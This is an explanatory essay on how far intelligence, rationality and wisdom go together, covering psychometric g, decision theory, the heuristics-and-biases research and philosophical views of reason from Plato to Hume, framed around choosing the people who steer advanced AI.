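# Intelligence, rationality and wisdom: how far they go together, and what that means for who steers advanced AI

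## What are intelligence, rationality and wisdom?

Intelligence, rationality and wisdom are three qualities of mind that people often treat as one in ordinary speech. Roughly, intelligence is the ability to solve problems, rationality is having sound beliefs and making sound choices, and wisdom is good judgement about what matters. The difference is important for advanced AI because companies and governments often pick the people who direct it for their high intelligence, and outsiders often trust those people for the same reason. Steering advanced AI means deciding whether, how fast, under what limits and for what ends people build and use it. If a company or government gives those decisions to the cleverest people it can find, will those people also reason and judge well?

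How far intelligence, rationality and wisdom go together depends partly on evidence and partly on what the words mean. In psychology, "intelligence" usually refers to general intelligence, or g, which is what performance on many different mental tests has in common. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) divides rationality into epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and instrumental rationality, which is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, though theories differ on what each requires in detail. Practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, is good judgement about what to aim at and what to do in uncertain situations where values conflict. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as the judicious use of knowledge, guided by ethical principles, rather than a mere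 stock of knowledge. Psychologists who study wisdom emphasise perspectival metacognition, the term *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) uses for managing one's own thinking by admitting ignorance, seeking other viewpoints, balancing interests and fitting the method to the context.

A medical example shows that intelligence, rationality and wisdom don't always go together. Suppose a brilliant cardiologist screens a patient with no symptoms for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test catches every real case, but it also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. When the result is positive, she tells the patient that he almost certainly has the disease. His chance of having it is only about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not. Stanovich and West use this problem,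 with an invented virus, and report that the most common answer is 95 percent. The cardiologist is as intelligent as ever, but she is far more confident than her evidence justifies.

Suppose she gets the arithmetic right and further tests confirm the disease. She recommends the operation with the best survival rate, which is rational given her goal of keeping patients alive. But the patient is 85 and would rather spend his remaining time at home than in a ward, and she never asks him. This time she fails in wisdom. Johnson and colleagues give the opposite example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. They note that most people would call this wise, but wouldn't say the same of solving a tricky integral.

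### How psychologists infer general intelligence

Psychologists infer g rather than observing it directly. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred it from children's school grades, after noticing that pupils who did well at one kind of mental task tended to do well at others. Later researchers have found the same pattern across many tests and cultures.

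The pattern consists of correlations (r), which show how closely two measures move together on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1, a person's score on one measure determines their score on the other, while at 0 it doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that the average correlation between different mental abilities is about 0.45 to 0.50, which is higher than most laypeople expect.

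Suppose a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at 0.5, and both use the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. People who score 130 on the verbal test, which puts them in about the top 2 percent, will average 115 on the spatial test. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight of these people will also reach 130 on the spatial test, and about one in eight will score below 100. An employer who hires on the verbal test alone will therefore get people with better than average spatial ability overall, but some will be below average. The square of the correlation is the shared variance, the portion of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. In this example it is 0.25, or a quarter.

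To get from such correlations to g, researchers give many people a wide battery of tests, calculate the correlation between every pair, and use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying quantities that would reproduce the whole table. In the simplest version there is only one such quantity, g, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their correlations with g. Two tests that each correlate at 0.7 with g would correlate at 0.49 with each other, close to the average that Gignac and Szodorai report, and g would account for 49 percent of the variance in each. Real batteries don't fit this model as neatly, but the results are similar. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests.

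Researchers disagree about what g is. The common view is that it is a real ability, or a general property of the brain such as processing speed, that causes people to do well or badly on all kinds of tests. Conway and colleagues argue instead that each test item draws on several mental processes, some involved in controlling attention, and that different tests draw on overlapping sets of these processes. Scores would then correlate even though no single process is used in every item, and g would be a result of the correlations, not their cause. Statistics alone cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts predict positive correlations among all the tests.

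Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person's working memory was better than usual, other kinds of memory tended to be better too, though these links were weaker than those found by comparing different people. This makes a common foundation more plausible, but nine tests of memory and speed are too narrow a set to show much about g as a whole. The dispute matters less than it might seem for choosing people, because high scorers on one test tend to do well on others whichever account is right.

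Psychologists also distinguish abilities more specific than g. The best-known division is Raymond Cattell's, between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. A typical test is Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker sees a sequence of abstract shapes and picks the one that continues it. Crystallized intelligence is the store of acquired knowledge and vocabulary. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence, having had less time to learn.

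Neither is the same as expertise. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who practised recalling strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached spans of 68 and 82, where a typical adult manages about seven. Such gains hardly transfer. In another experiment, training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. So a superb record in machine learning is good evidence of expertise in machine learning but weaker evidence of g, and inferring rationality or wisdom from it takes a further step.

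Intelligence tests also leave some things out by design. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a *maximal* capacity to achieve novel goals, and they require test tasks to have agreed, checkable answers. Both conditions make sense for a test, but they also make g somewhat different from rationality and wisdom. A test of maximal capacity measures what people can do when they try, while how rationally they think from day to day may also depend on their thinking dispositions, such as an inclination to look for contrary evidence. The problems that call for wisdom often have no agreed answer. Johnson and colleagues describe them as intractable because, for instance, the values at stake may not fit on one scale, or nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities.

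### What "separate" can mean

Psychologists sometimes say that rationality or wisdom is "separate" from intelligence, which can mean two things. The traits may be unrelated, with a correlation near zero, like height and chess skill among adults. Or they may be related but distinct, like height and weight. Tall people are heavier on average, but people of the same height can differ widely in weight. Choosing intelligent people would do nothing to select for rationality if the two traits were unrelated, but would help somewhat if they were related, depending on the size of the correlation.

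Measurement error complicates the matter. People have off days and make lucky guesses, and short tests suffer most from this kind of noise, which usually makes two traits look less related than they are. Researchers therefore often estimate a latent correlation: the correlation between the traits that several tests have in common, with measurement error removed. The simplest method is again Spearman's. It uses each test's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how consistently the test ranks people:

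latent correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If both tests in the earlier example have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation of 0.5 becomes a latent correlation of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and the shared variance rises from 25 to 39 percent. If the second test has a reliability of only 0.5, the latent correlation is 0.79 and the shared variance about 62 percent. From the same observed scores, one reader could fairly report that the two traits share a quarter of their variation, and another that they share well over half.

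The correction is legitimate, but it can mislead when the tests are weak. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a small simulation using realistic values for a notoriously noisy family of attention tasks. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. Even with better measures, the result depends on which estimate of reliability goes into the formula. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos*, a review of attractiveness ratings, corrects an observed correlation of 0.70 to 0.96 with one estimate and 0.83 with another. The first suggests a single trait, while the second leaves some room for a difference. Latent correlations are usually the better guide to how two traits are related, but a high one based on unreliable tests deserves some suspicion. They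 also describe the traits themselves, whereas an employer has only the noisy scores.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

AI researchers often use the word "intelligence" differently. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition that could apply to any machine as well as to people and animals. They collected psychologists' definitions and found a shared idea of an individual who deals with an environment, has some goal in it, and cannot know everything about it in advance. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

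They also turned this into a formula. In simplified notation, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate, subject to a cap on total reward. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. Nobody can work out this sum for a real agent, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out, so it is no use for assessing job candidates. It does make the concept precise, and the contrast with g is sharp. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and g would be undetectable if everyone performed alike. Legg and Hutter's measure is absolute and would apply to the only agent in the universe.

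On this definition, instrumental rationality is part of intelligence, because an agent scores well mostly by choosing the actions that best serve its goals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly treats the formula as a measure of performance in decision making, though it rejects the extra weight on simple environments. The definition also doesn't separate having an ability from using it. An agent that wastes its abilities collects less reward and so counts as less intelligent, whereas a person with a high IQ who makes careless decisions still has a high IQ. This is part of why Gignac and Szodorai object to the definition, which they say does not specify *maximal* capacity.

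The argument over whether intelligent people are rational is therefore partly about what the words mean. An AI researcher who uses Legg and Hutter's definition may find "highly intelligent but bad at pursuing their goals" almost contradictory, while to a psychologist it describes an ordinary sort of person. Psychologists have added to the confusion. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, identified intelligence with judgement and "good sense", and David Wechsler, whose tests became the standard, included the ability to "think rationally" in his definition. Yet Stanovich and West point out that the items on widely used intelligence tests are nothing like measures of decision making.

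The goal-achievement definition implies that the most powerful people are the most intelligent. In his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes offering roughly this definition in conversation. The other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that his definition had amounted to power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result, but then the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that a president has it because hundreds of millions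 of people regard the government as legitimate.

This objection applies more to the one-line definition than to the formula. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up performance over a vast range of environments, while Stalin succeeded in one, where he had a party and a police force to carry out his orders. We don't know how he would have done elsewhere without them. But no one can rerun a person's life in other environments, so in practice people judge someone's ability to achieve goals by what that person has achieved, which also depends on position, allies and luck. A board that infers the intelligence of an AI company's founder from the company's valuation is making the mistake Patel describes.

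Legg and Hutter's definition does not cover wisdom. Their formula takes the reward as given, so an agent can score well whether its goal is admirable or terrible (the orthogonality thesis, a claim about AI systems, builds on a similar idea). Anyone steering advanced AI has to decide what the goals should be, so this measure, even if someone could calculate it, would leave out much of what the job requires. The definition of g settles even less, and researchers have to test whether people who score high on mental tests also hold accurate beliefs, choose well and judge wisely.

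## What makes a belief or a decision rational?

To find out whether intelligent people hold accurate beliefs and choose well, researchers need a standard for both. Most use probability theory to judge beliefs (epistemic rationality) and expected utility theory to judge choices (instrumental rationality). Both theories mainly require consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Some philosophers think an account of rationality should also assess a person's ends, but the standard theory takes them as given.

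### Beliefs that add up

In probability theory, belief comes in degrees. A person might be 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow. The theory requires that no degree of belief is below zero and that certainties get 100 percent. When two possibilities exclude each other, confidence that one or the other will happen must equal the sum of the confidence in each. Confidence in rain and confidence in no rain must therefore add up to 100 percent.

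The best-known reason to obey these rules is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose Ann is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 percent confident that it won't. If she bets as she believes, she will think 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If she were 40 percent confident in each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 0.80, and she would have to pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

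If someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules.

But Ann can refuse to bet. A generous bookmaker could also reverse the bets, buying both tickets from her for 1.20 and collecting only 1, which would give her a sure profit. The argument therefore can't depend on people actually losing money. It works better as a way of showing an inconsistency, which is how Ramsey understood incoherent beliefs. Ann's inconsistency is that she values the pair of tickets at 1.20 although it is certain to pay 1.

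A harder problem is that the rules demand complete confidence in every logical truth, including those that nobody has recognised yet. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated logical statement is true might be 50 percent confident in it. If the statement is true, that breaks the rules, even though 50 percent seems more reasonable than certainty.

### Beliefs that follow the evidence

Consistent beliefs can still be wildly wrong. A man who is 99 percent confident that the moon landings were fake and 1 percent confident that they were real is consistent, because the two probabilities sum to 100 percent. Bayes' rule connects beliefs to evidence by specifying how much new information should change a degree of belief.

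Take a disease that affects 1 percent of people. A test detects 99.5 percent of cases and gives a false alarm for 0.5 percent of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, it is tempting to put the chance of illness at 99.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 × 0.995 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.67

A third of the positive results are false alarms, even though the test is nearly perfect, because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 199 (99.5 divided by 0.5), which raises them from 1:99 to about 2:1. After a positive result, the chance of illness would be 96 percent if a tenth of people had the disease, but only 17 percent if one in a thousand did. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for overlooking how common a disease is, as the cardiologist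 did with her patient who had no symptoms.

A second positive test would multiply the odds by 199 again, if its errors were independent of the first test's, and would raise the chance of illness to 99.75 percent. Evidence can thus overcome a low starting probability. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply a starting probability when nobody has counted the cases. The man who doubts the moon landings can follow the rule and keep his opinion if he starts by assuming that NASA would fabricate any evidence.

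### Choices that serve a person's goals

Expected utility theory combines beliefs with preferences. A utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If her utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, leaving it would yield 4.4 and taking it 4, so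 she should leave it. She ranks the outcomes in the same order both times, but the answer changes because it depends on how strongly she prefers one to another. Her preferences needn't be selfish. The theory also applies to someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get such numbers from preferences. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok stands three-quarters of the way up her scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person can be described as maximising expected utility if, and only if, her preferences meet four conditions:

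- **Completeness:** she can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** her preferences don't run in a circle.
- **Continuity:** for any option that ranks between a better and a worse one, there is some gamble on those two that she finds equally good.
- **Independence:** she ignores whatever two options have in common.

In most real decisions, nobody supplies the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases in 1954. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. If her preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, we can infer both her probabilities and her utilities from them.

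The usual defence of transitivity resembles the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she starts with a trip to Amsterdam, she will swap it for Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, ending up where she began with less money. Independence is harder to defend because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500.

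No set of utilities fits both choices. In each pair, the option with the $2,500 prize adds one chance in 100 of getting nothing but offers 33 chances in 100 of an extra $100. The remaining 66 chances pay the same under both options, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice. Yet many people see nothing irrational in giving up a chance of an extra $100 to avoid the risk of getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. The others are infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, and probabilities too vague for a single number.

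### Accuracy and "winning"

A looser definition is common on LessWrong, an online community devoted to better reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines epistemic rationality in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009) as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". He sometimes calls the second "winning", but adds that this doesn't mean winning at other people's expense, since a person's values can include other people. He values probability theory and decision theory because he expects them to lead to truth and success. Where the formal rules are inadequate, he relies on those aims instead.

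Newcomb's problem is one such case. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. She may take both or only the closed one, which holds $1 million if the predictor expected her to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice can cause. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so the closed box alone is worth $900,000 on average, against $101,000 for both. Under both theories she should maximise expected utility, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it. Yudkowsky thinks she should stop arguing over the word "rational" and just say she would rather have a million dollars.

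The word "systematically" in his definition excludes winning by luck. Someone who spends the rent on lottery tickets and hits the jackpot has won, but not by a method that would usually work. Judging people by whether they have won therefore has the same flaw as judging a founder by the company's valuation.

### The Linda problem

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began comparing people's judgements with the formal rules. They argued that people often judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well but lead to predictable mistakes. The most famous experiment in this research programme, known as heuristics and biases, appears in Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social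 justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

Of 142 undergraduates, 85 percent judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Their answer broke the conjunction rule, one of the simplest in probability theory, which says that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda, and feminism improves the fit. Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, later described this as attribute substitution, in which people answer an easy question (how much does she resemble a feminist bank teller?) instead of a harder one about probability.

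The two psychologists tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule.

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Choose the better of two arguments, one for each answer | 58 undergraduates | 65% |
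| Rate them with "bank teller" reworded as "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. In another version, the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight, and 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, compared with 89 percent of students with no training in statistics.

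Professional expertise didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank how likely various symptoms were in patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average, 91 percent ranked a combination like shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis alone. When a separate group of doctors learned they had made the same error, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

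Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the figures don't measure how often people break the rule in daily life. They also denied that such errors show people to be generally inept, and compared the errors to optical illusions, which help scientists understand normal vision. The practical worry is that people tend more generally to overrate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one, although adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable.

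### Cohen's defence: slips, not irrationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. People worked out the rules of good reasoning, he said, by reflecting on their own judgements and organising them into a system. He concluded that the rules describe a competence people already have, and that wrong answers are errors of performance, just as a tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know English.

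Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results fit this view. Untrained participants generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, and most didn't try to defend their answers afterwards. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

But slips of the tongue vary with circumstances, whereas most people get the Linda problem wrong in the same direction. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied to Cohen that people who make one such error also tend to make others, which suggests something more lasting than a slip. The results for the two arguments are also hard for Cohen to explain, because 65 percent of participants preferred the argument from resemblance even with the correct reasoning in front of them. Many seem to know the rule without seeing that it settles the question.

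Cohen's argument also has a gap. Even if the rules came from human reflection, the people who did the reflecting may have been a small minority, and it doesn't follow that everyone shares their competence. The distinction between not knowing the rules and failing to apply them also matters less when choosing a decision-maker, because someone who knows the rules but regularly fails to apply them will still make bad decisions.

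### Limited time and limited minds

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has realistic information and computing power, an idea he called bounded rationality. No one can be perfectly consistent. Thirty yes-or-no questions already have more than a billion possible combinations of answers to check, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can calculate and obey the mathematics in most real problems.

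Savage saw the difficulty too. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires her to calculate the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

Simon's answer was to judge the procedure a person uses as well as the resulting belief or choice. One sensible procedure is to set a threshold and take the first option that meets it, as people often do when they look for a flat. We can judge procedures and still keep the mathematical standard. The encyclopedia entry draws an analogy with arithmetic. The same axioms define the correct answer for children and adults, but nobody teaches children to add from the axioms. Similarly, probability theory might define the right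 answer even if the best advice for reaching it is to use a simpler method.

In resource rationality, an account by the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, the best way to think is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and effort it takes. Suppose the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella could look up a perfect forecast. She would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 if she doesn't look. The forecast is therefore worth 2 to her, and if the time and trouble of checking it would lower her utility by more than that, she is rational to take the umbrella without checking.

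This theory gives a principled account of when a shortcut is good enough, but it has two weaknesses. First, working out the best way to think also takes thought, so a person can't apply the formula to every choice about how to think. Second, researchers who can decide after the fact how heavily to count the time and effort of thinking can make almost any mistake look rational, so the theory is testable only if they measure or fix that weight beforehand.

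### Kahneman against Gigerenzer

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further than Simon in defending shortcuts. He argues that a simple rule can be *more* accurate than a complicated calculation when it suits its environment, a fit he calls ecological rationality. One of his rules, "take the best", can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. The guesser checks clues, such as whether a city is a national capital, from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that favours either city. Ignoring the other clues can improve the guess when experience is scarce, because a formula that uses every clue also picks up coincidences in the few cases it was based on. The rule does badly where many weaker clues together outweigh the best one. *Inquiry under bounds* notes that the same mental process can be fast and accurate in one environment and slow and inaccurate in another.

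Kahneman and Gigerenzer agreed that people rely on shortcuts but disagreed about whether experiments like the Linda problem reveal real errors. They debated this in print in 1996. Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech, and that on one respectable view of statistics, probabilities apply to repeated events and not to a single person like Linda. He also argued that many biases disappear when people get the same problem in natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases. The base-rate problem becomes much easier this way. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and the test flags practically all of them. It also flags about 5 of the 990 who are healthy. So about 10 of the 15 people who test positive are ill.

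Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect themselves in 1983. They asked people to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 percent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When people instead estimated how many men out of 100 were in each group, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and it fell to 11 percent when they also estimated how many were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other.

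These figures support Gigerenzer's claim that the format matters a great deal, but they also count against his first objection. The version with the 65 percent error rate already asked about a group of men, so doubts about single events can't explain the mistakes. Asking for counts doesn't always help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked other people how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

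The ambiguity of "probable" doesn't explain everything either. In one experiment that never used the word, students picked one of three sequences of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. With real money at stake, 65 percent chose the longer one, presumably because it looked more like what a mostly green die would produce.

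The errors are therefore real, but how often people make them depends heavily on how the question is posed. The economist Jason Collins takes a similar view in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of the 1996 exchange. He sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme and agrees that many of the heuristics Kahneman and Tversky proposed have weaknesses, but he has much less sympathy for the attempt to overturn their findings.

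### Every test of rationality needs a standard

Stanovich and West's work led to a prototype test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) presents it as a way to measure skills that intelligence tests don't explicitly assess. Whoever writes the answer key for such a test has to decide what counts as rational.

Who counts as rational depends on the standard used. The man who doubts the moon landings would pass a test of consistency but fail one of accuracy. A person who takes the certain $2,400 and then gambles on the $2,500 breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, but may be getting exactly what she wants. Someone who guesses a remote digit of π is irrational by Savage's theory but not by Simon's. A student who picks the feminist bank teller fails by the standard of probability theory, though Cohen would say she had only made a slip.

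The wording of the questions also affects how rational people appear. Most people would seem irrational on a test made up of problems like Linda's, but rational on one with questions about 100 men in a health survey. If intelligent people do better on one of these tests than on the other, how strong the link between intelligence and rationality looks will depend on which test the researcher chose.

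Some of the answers that rationality tests count as correct are easier to defend than others. The conjunction rule holds in ordinary probability theory and, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, in several of its rivals, so most theorists would agree with a test-writer who marks people down for breaking it. But decision theorists still disagree about whether Allais's choices are irrational, so marking people down for them means taking a side in that dispute.

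## Is rationality more than pursuing one's goals well?

Expected utility theory takes a person's ends as given, so someone who wants to ruin a rival and picks the most effective way to do it counts as fully rational. Philosophers in Greece, China, India and modern Europe have thought that this account leaves out much of what reason does. Some hold that reason also judges which ends are worth having or keeps a person's desires in order. Others think it governs how people deal with one another.

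### Reason as ruler of the self

In the *Republic*, Plato argues that the soul must have parts because people can be in conflict with themselves. Some people are thirsty but refuse to drink, perhaps because they are about to have surgery. The same thing can't pull towards a drink and away from it at the same moment, so one part of them, which Plato calls appetite, must want the drink while another, which he calls reason, forbids it. He adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger and pride, because a man named Leontius was furious with himself for wanting to stare at some corpses. Plato says reason should rule because it is wise and plans for the whole soul.

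For Plato, reason does more than calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that each part of the soul has its own aims. Appetite pursues bodily satisfaction and the money that buys it, spirit pursues honour, and reason pursues wisdom and whatever is really good for the person. A man ruled by appetite may be very clever about money, but his reason wrongly serves his appetite instead of pursuing its own aims.

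In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs raised a serious objection to Plato's argument, which set out to show why people should act justly but ended up praising people whose souls are in order. Someone with an orderly soul might still treat others badly, and a disciplined, far-sighted swindler seems possible. Plato could answer that people who know the good will want to spread it. But by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, he says eight times that the philosophers in his ideal city will have to be compelled to rule. He could also answer that only a good upbringing produces an orderly soul, and that it produces decent behaviour too, but then much of the credit for that behaviour belongs to the upbringing.

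The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, writing in China in the third century BC, started from a similar observation. People want to live more than they want anything else, he wrote, yet some choose to die. They still want to live, but their *xin*, the heart-mind that both thinks and feels, does not approve of living in their circumstances. Desires come from nature and nobody can get rid of them, so what matters is whether the heart-mind approves of the right things. It learns to do so through years of study and ritual, which for Xunzi covers everything from funerals to everyday manners. He thought that early kings created the rituals because people with unlimited desires and limited goods fought one another and ended up poor. The rituals gave everyone a share and trained their desires to fit. On this view, people learn good judgement from a tradition and practise it together, and even a clever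 adult could not work it out alone as a set of rules.

The rival philosopher Mozi had already objected that people confuse what is customary with what is right. He told of a country where families killed and ate their firstborn sons and considered it proper. Xunzi thought Mozi focused so much on usefulness that he missed the value of rituals, which prevent strife and give people a way to express grief and joy. These benefits are a good reason to have some rituals, but a weaker reason to trust the ones a person happens to inherit.

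### Hume: reason serves desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason is "the slave of the passions". Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Since reason can't start an action, Hume infers that it can't stop one either, because only an opposing impulse could do that.

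He adds that a passion can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise it isn't contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume is more permissive than expected utility theorists, since he doesn't think it contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good.

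Hume also has an explanation for Plato's thirsty man. He thought some desires, such as the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his account, the man refuses the drink because a calm desire outweighs a violent one. Specialists debate whether Xunzi's heart-mind works in the same way. The philosopher David Wong has argued that the heart-mind's approval can override a desire only by drawing on the person's other desires, which would put Xunzi closer to Hume than to Plato.

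Hume's exception for false beliefs may allow more criticism of ends than he expected. The eighth-century Indian Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva argued that selfishness rests on a false belief. He thought people care most about their own suffering because they believe in a lasting self that owns it. But a person, he argued, is only a series of events, and a series is no more a separate thing than a queue is. If nobody owns suffering, people should try to prevent it wherever it occurs. But someone who accepts this argument might as easily stop caring about his own future as start caring about other people's. Hume would say the conclusion needs compassion as well as a true belief about the self.

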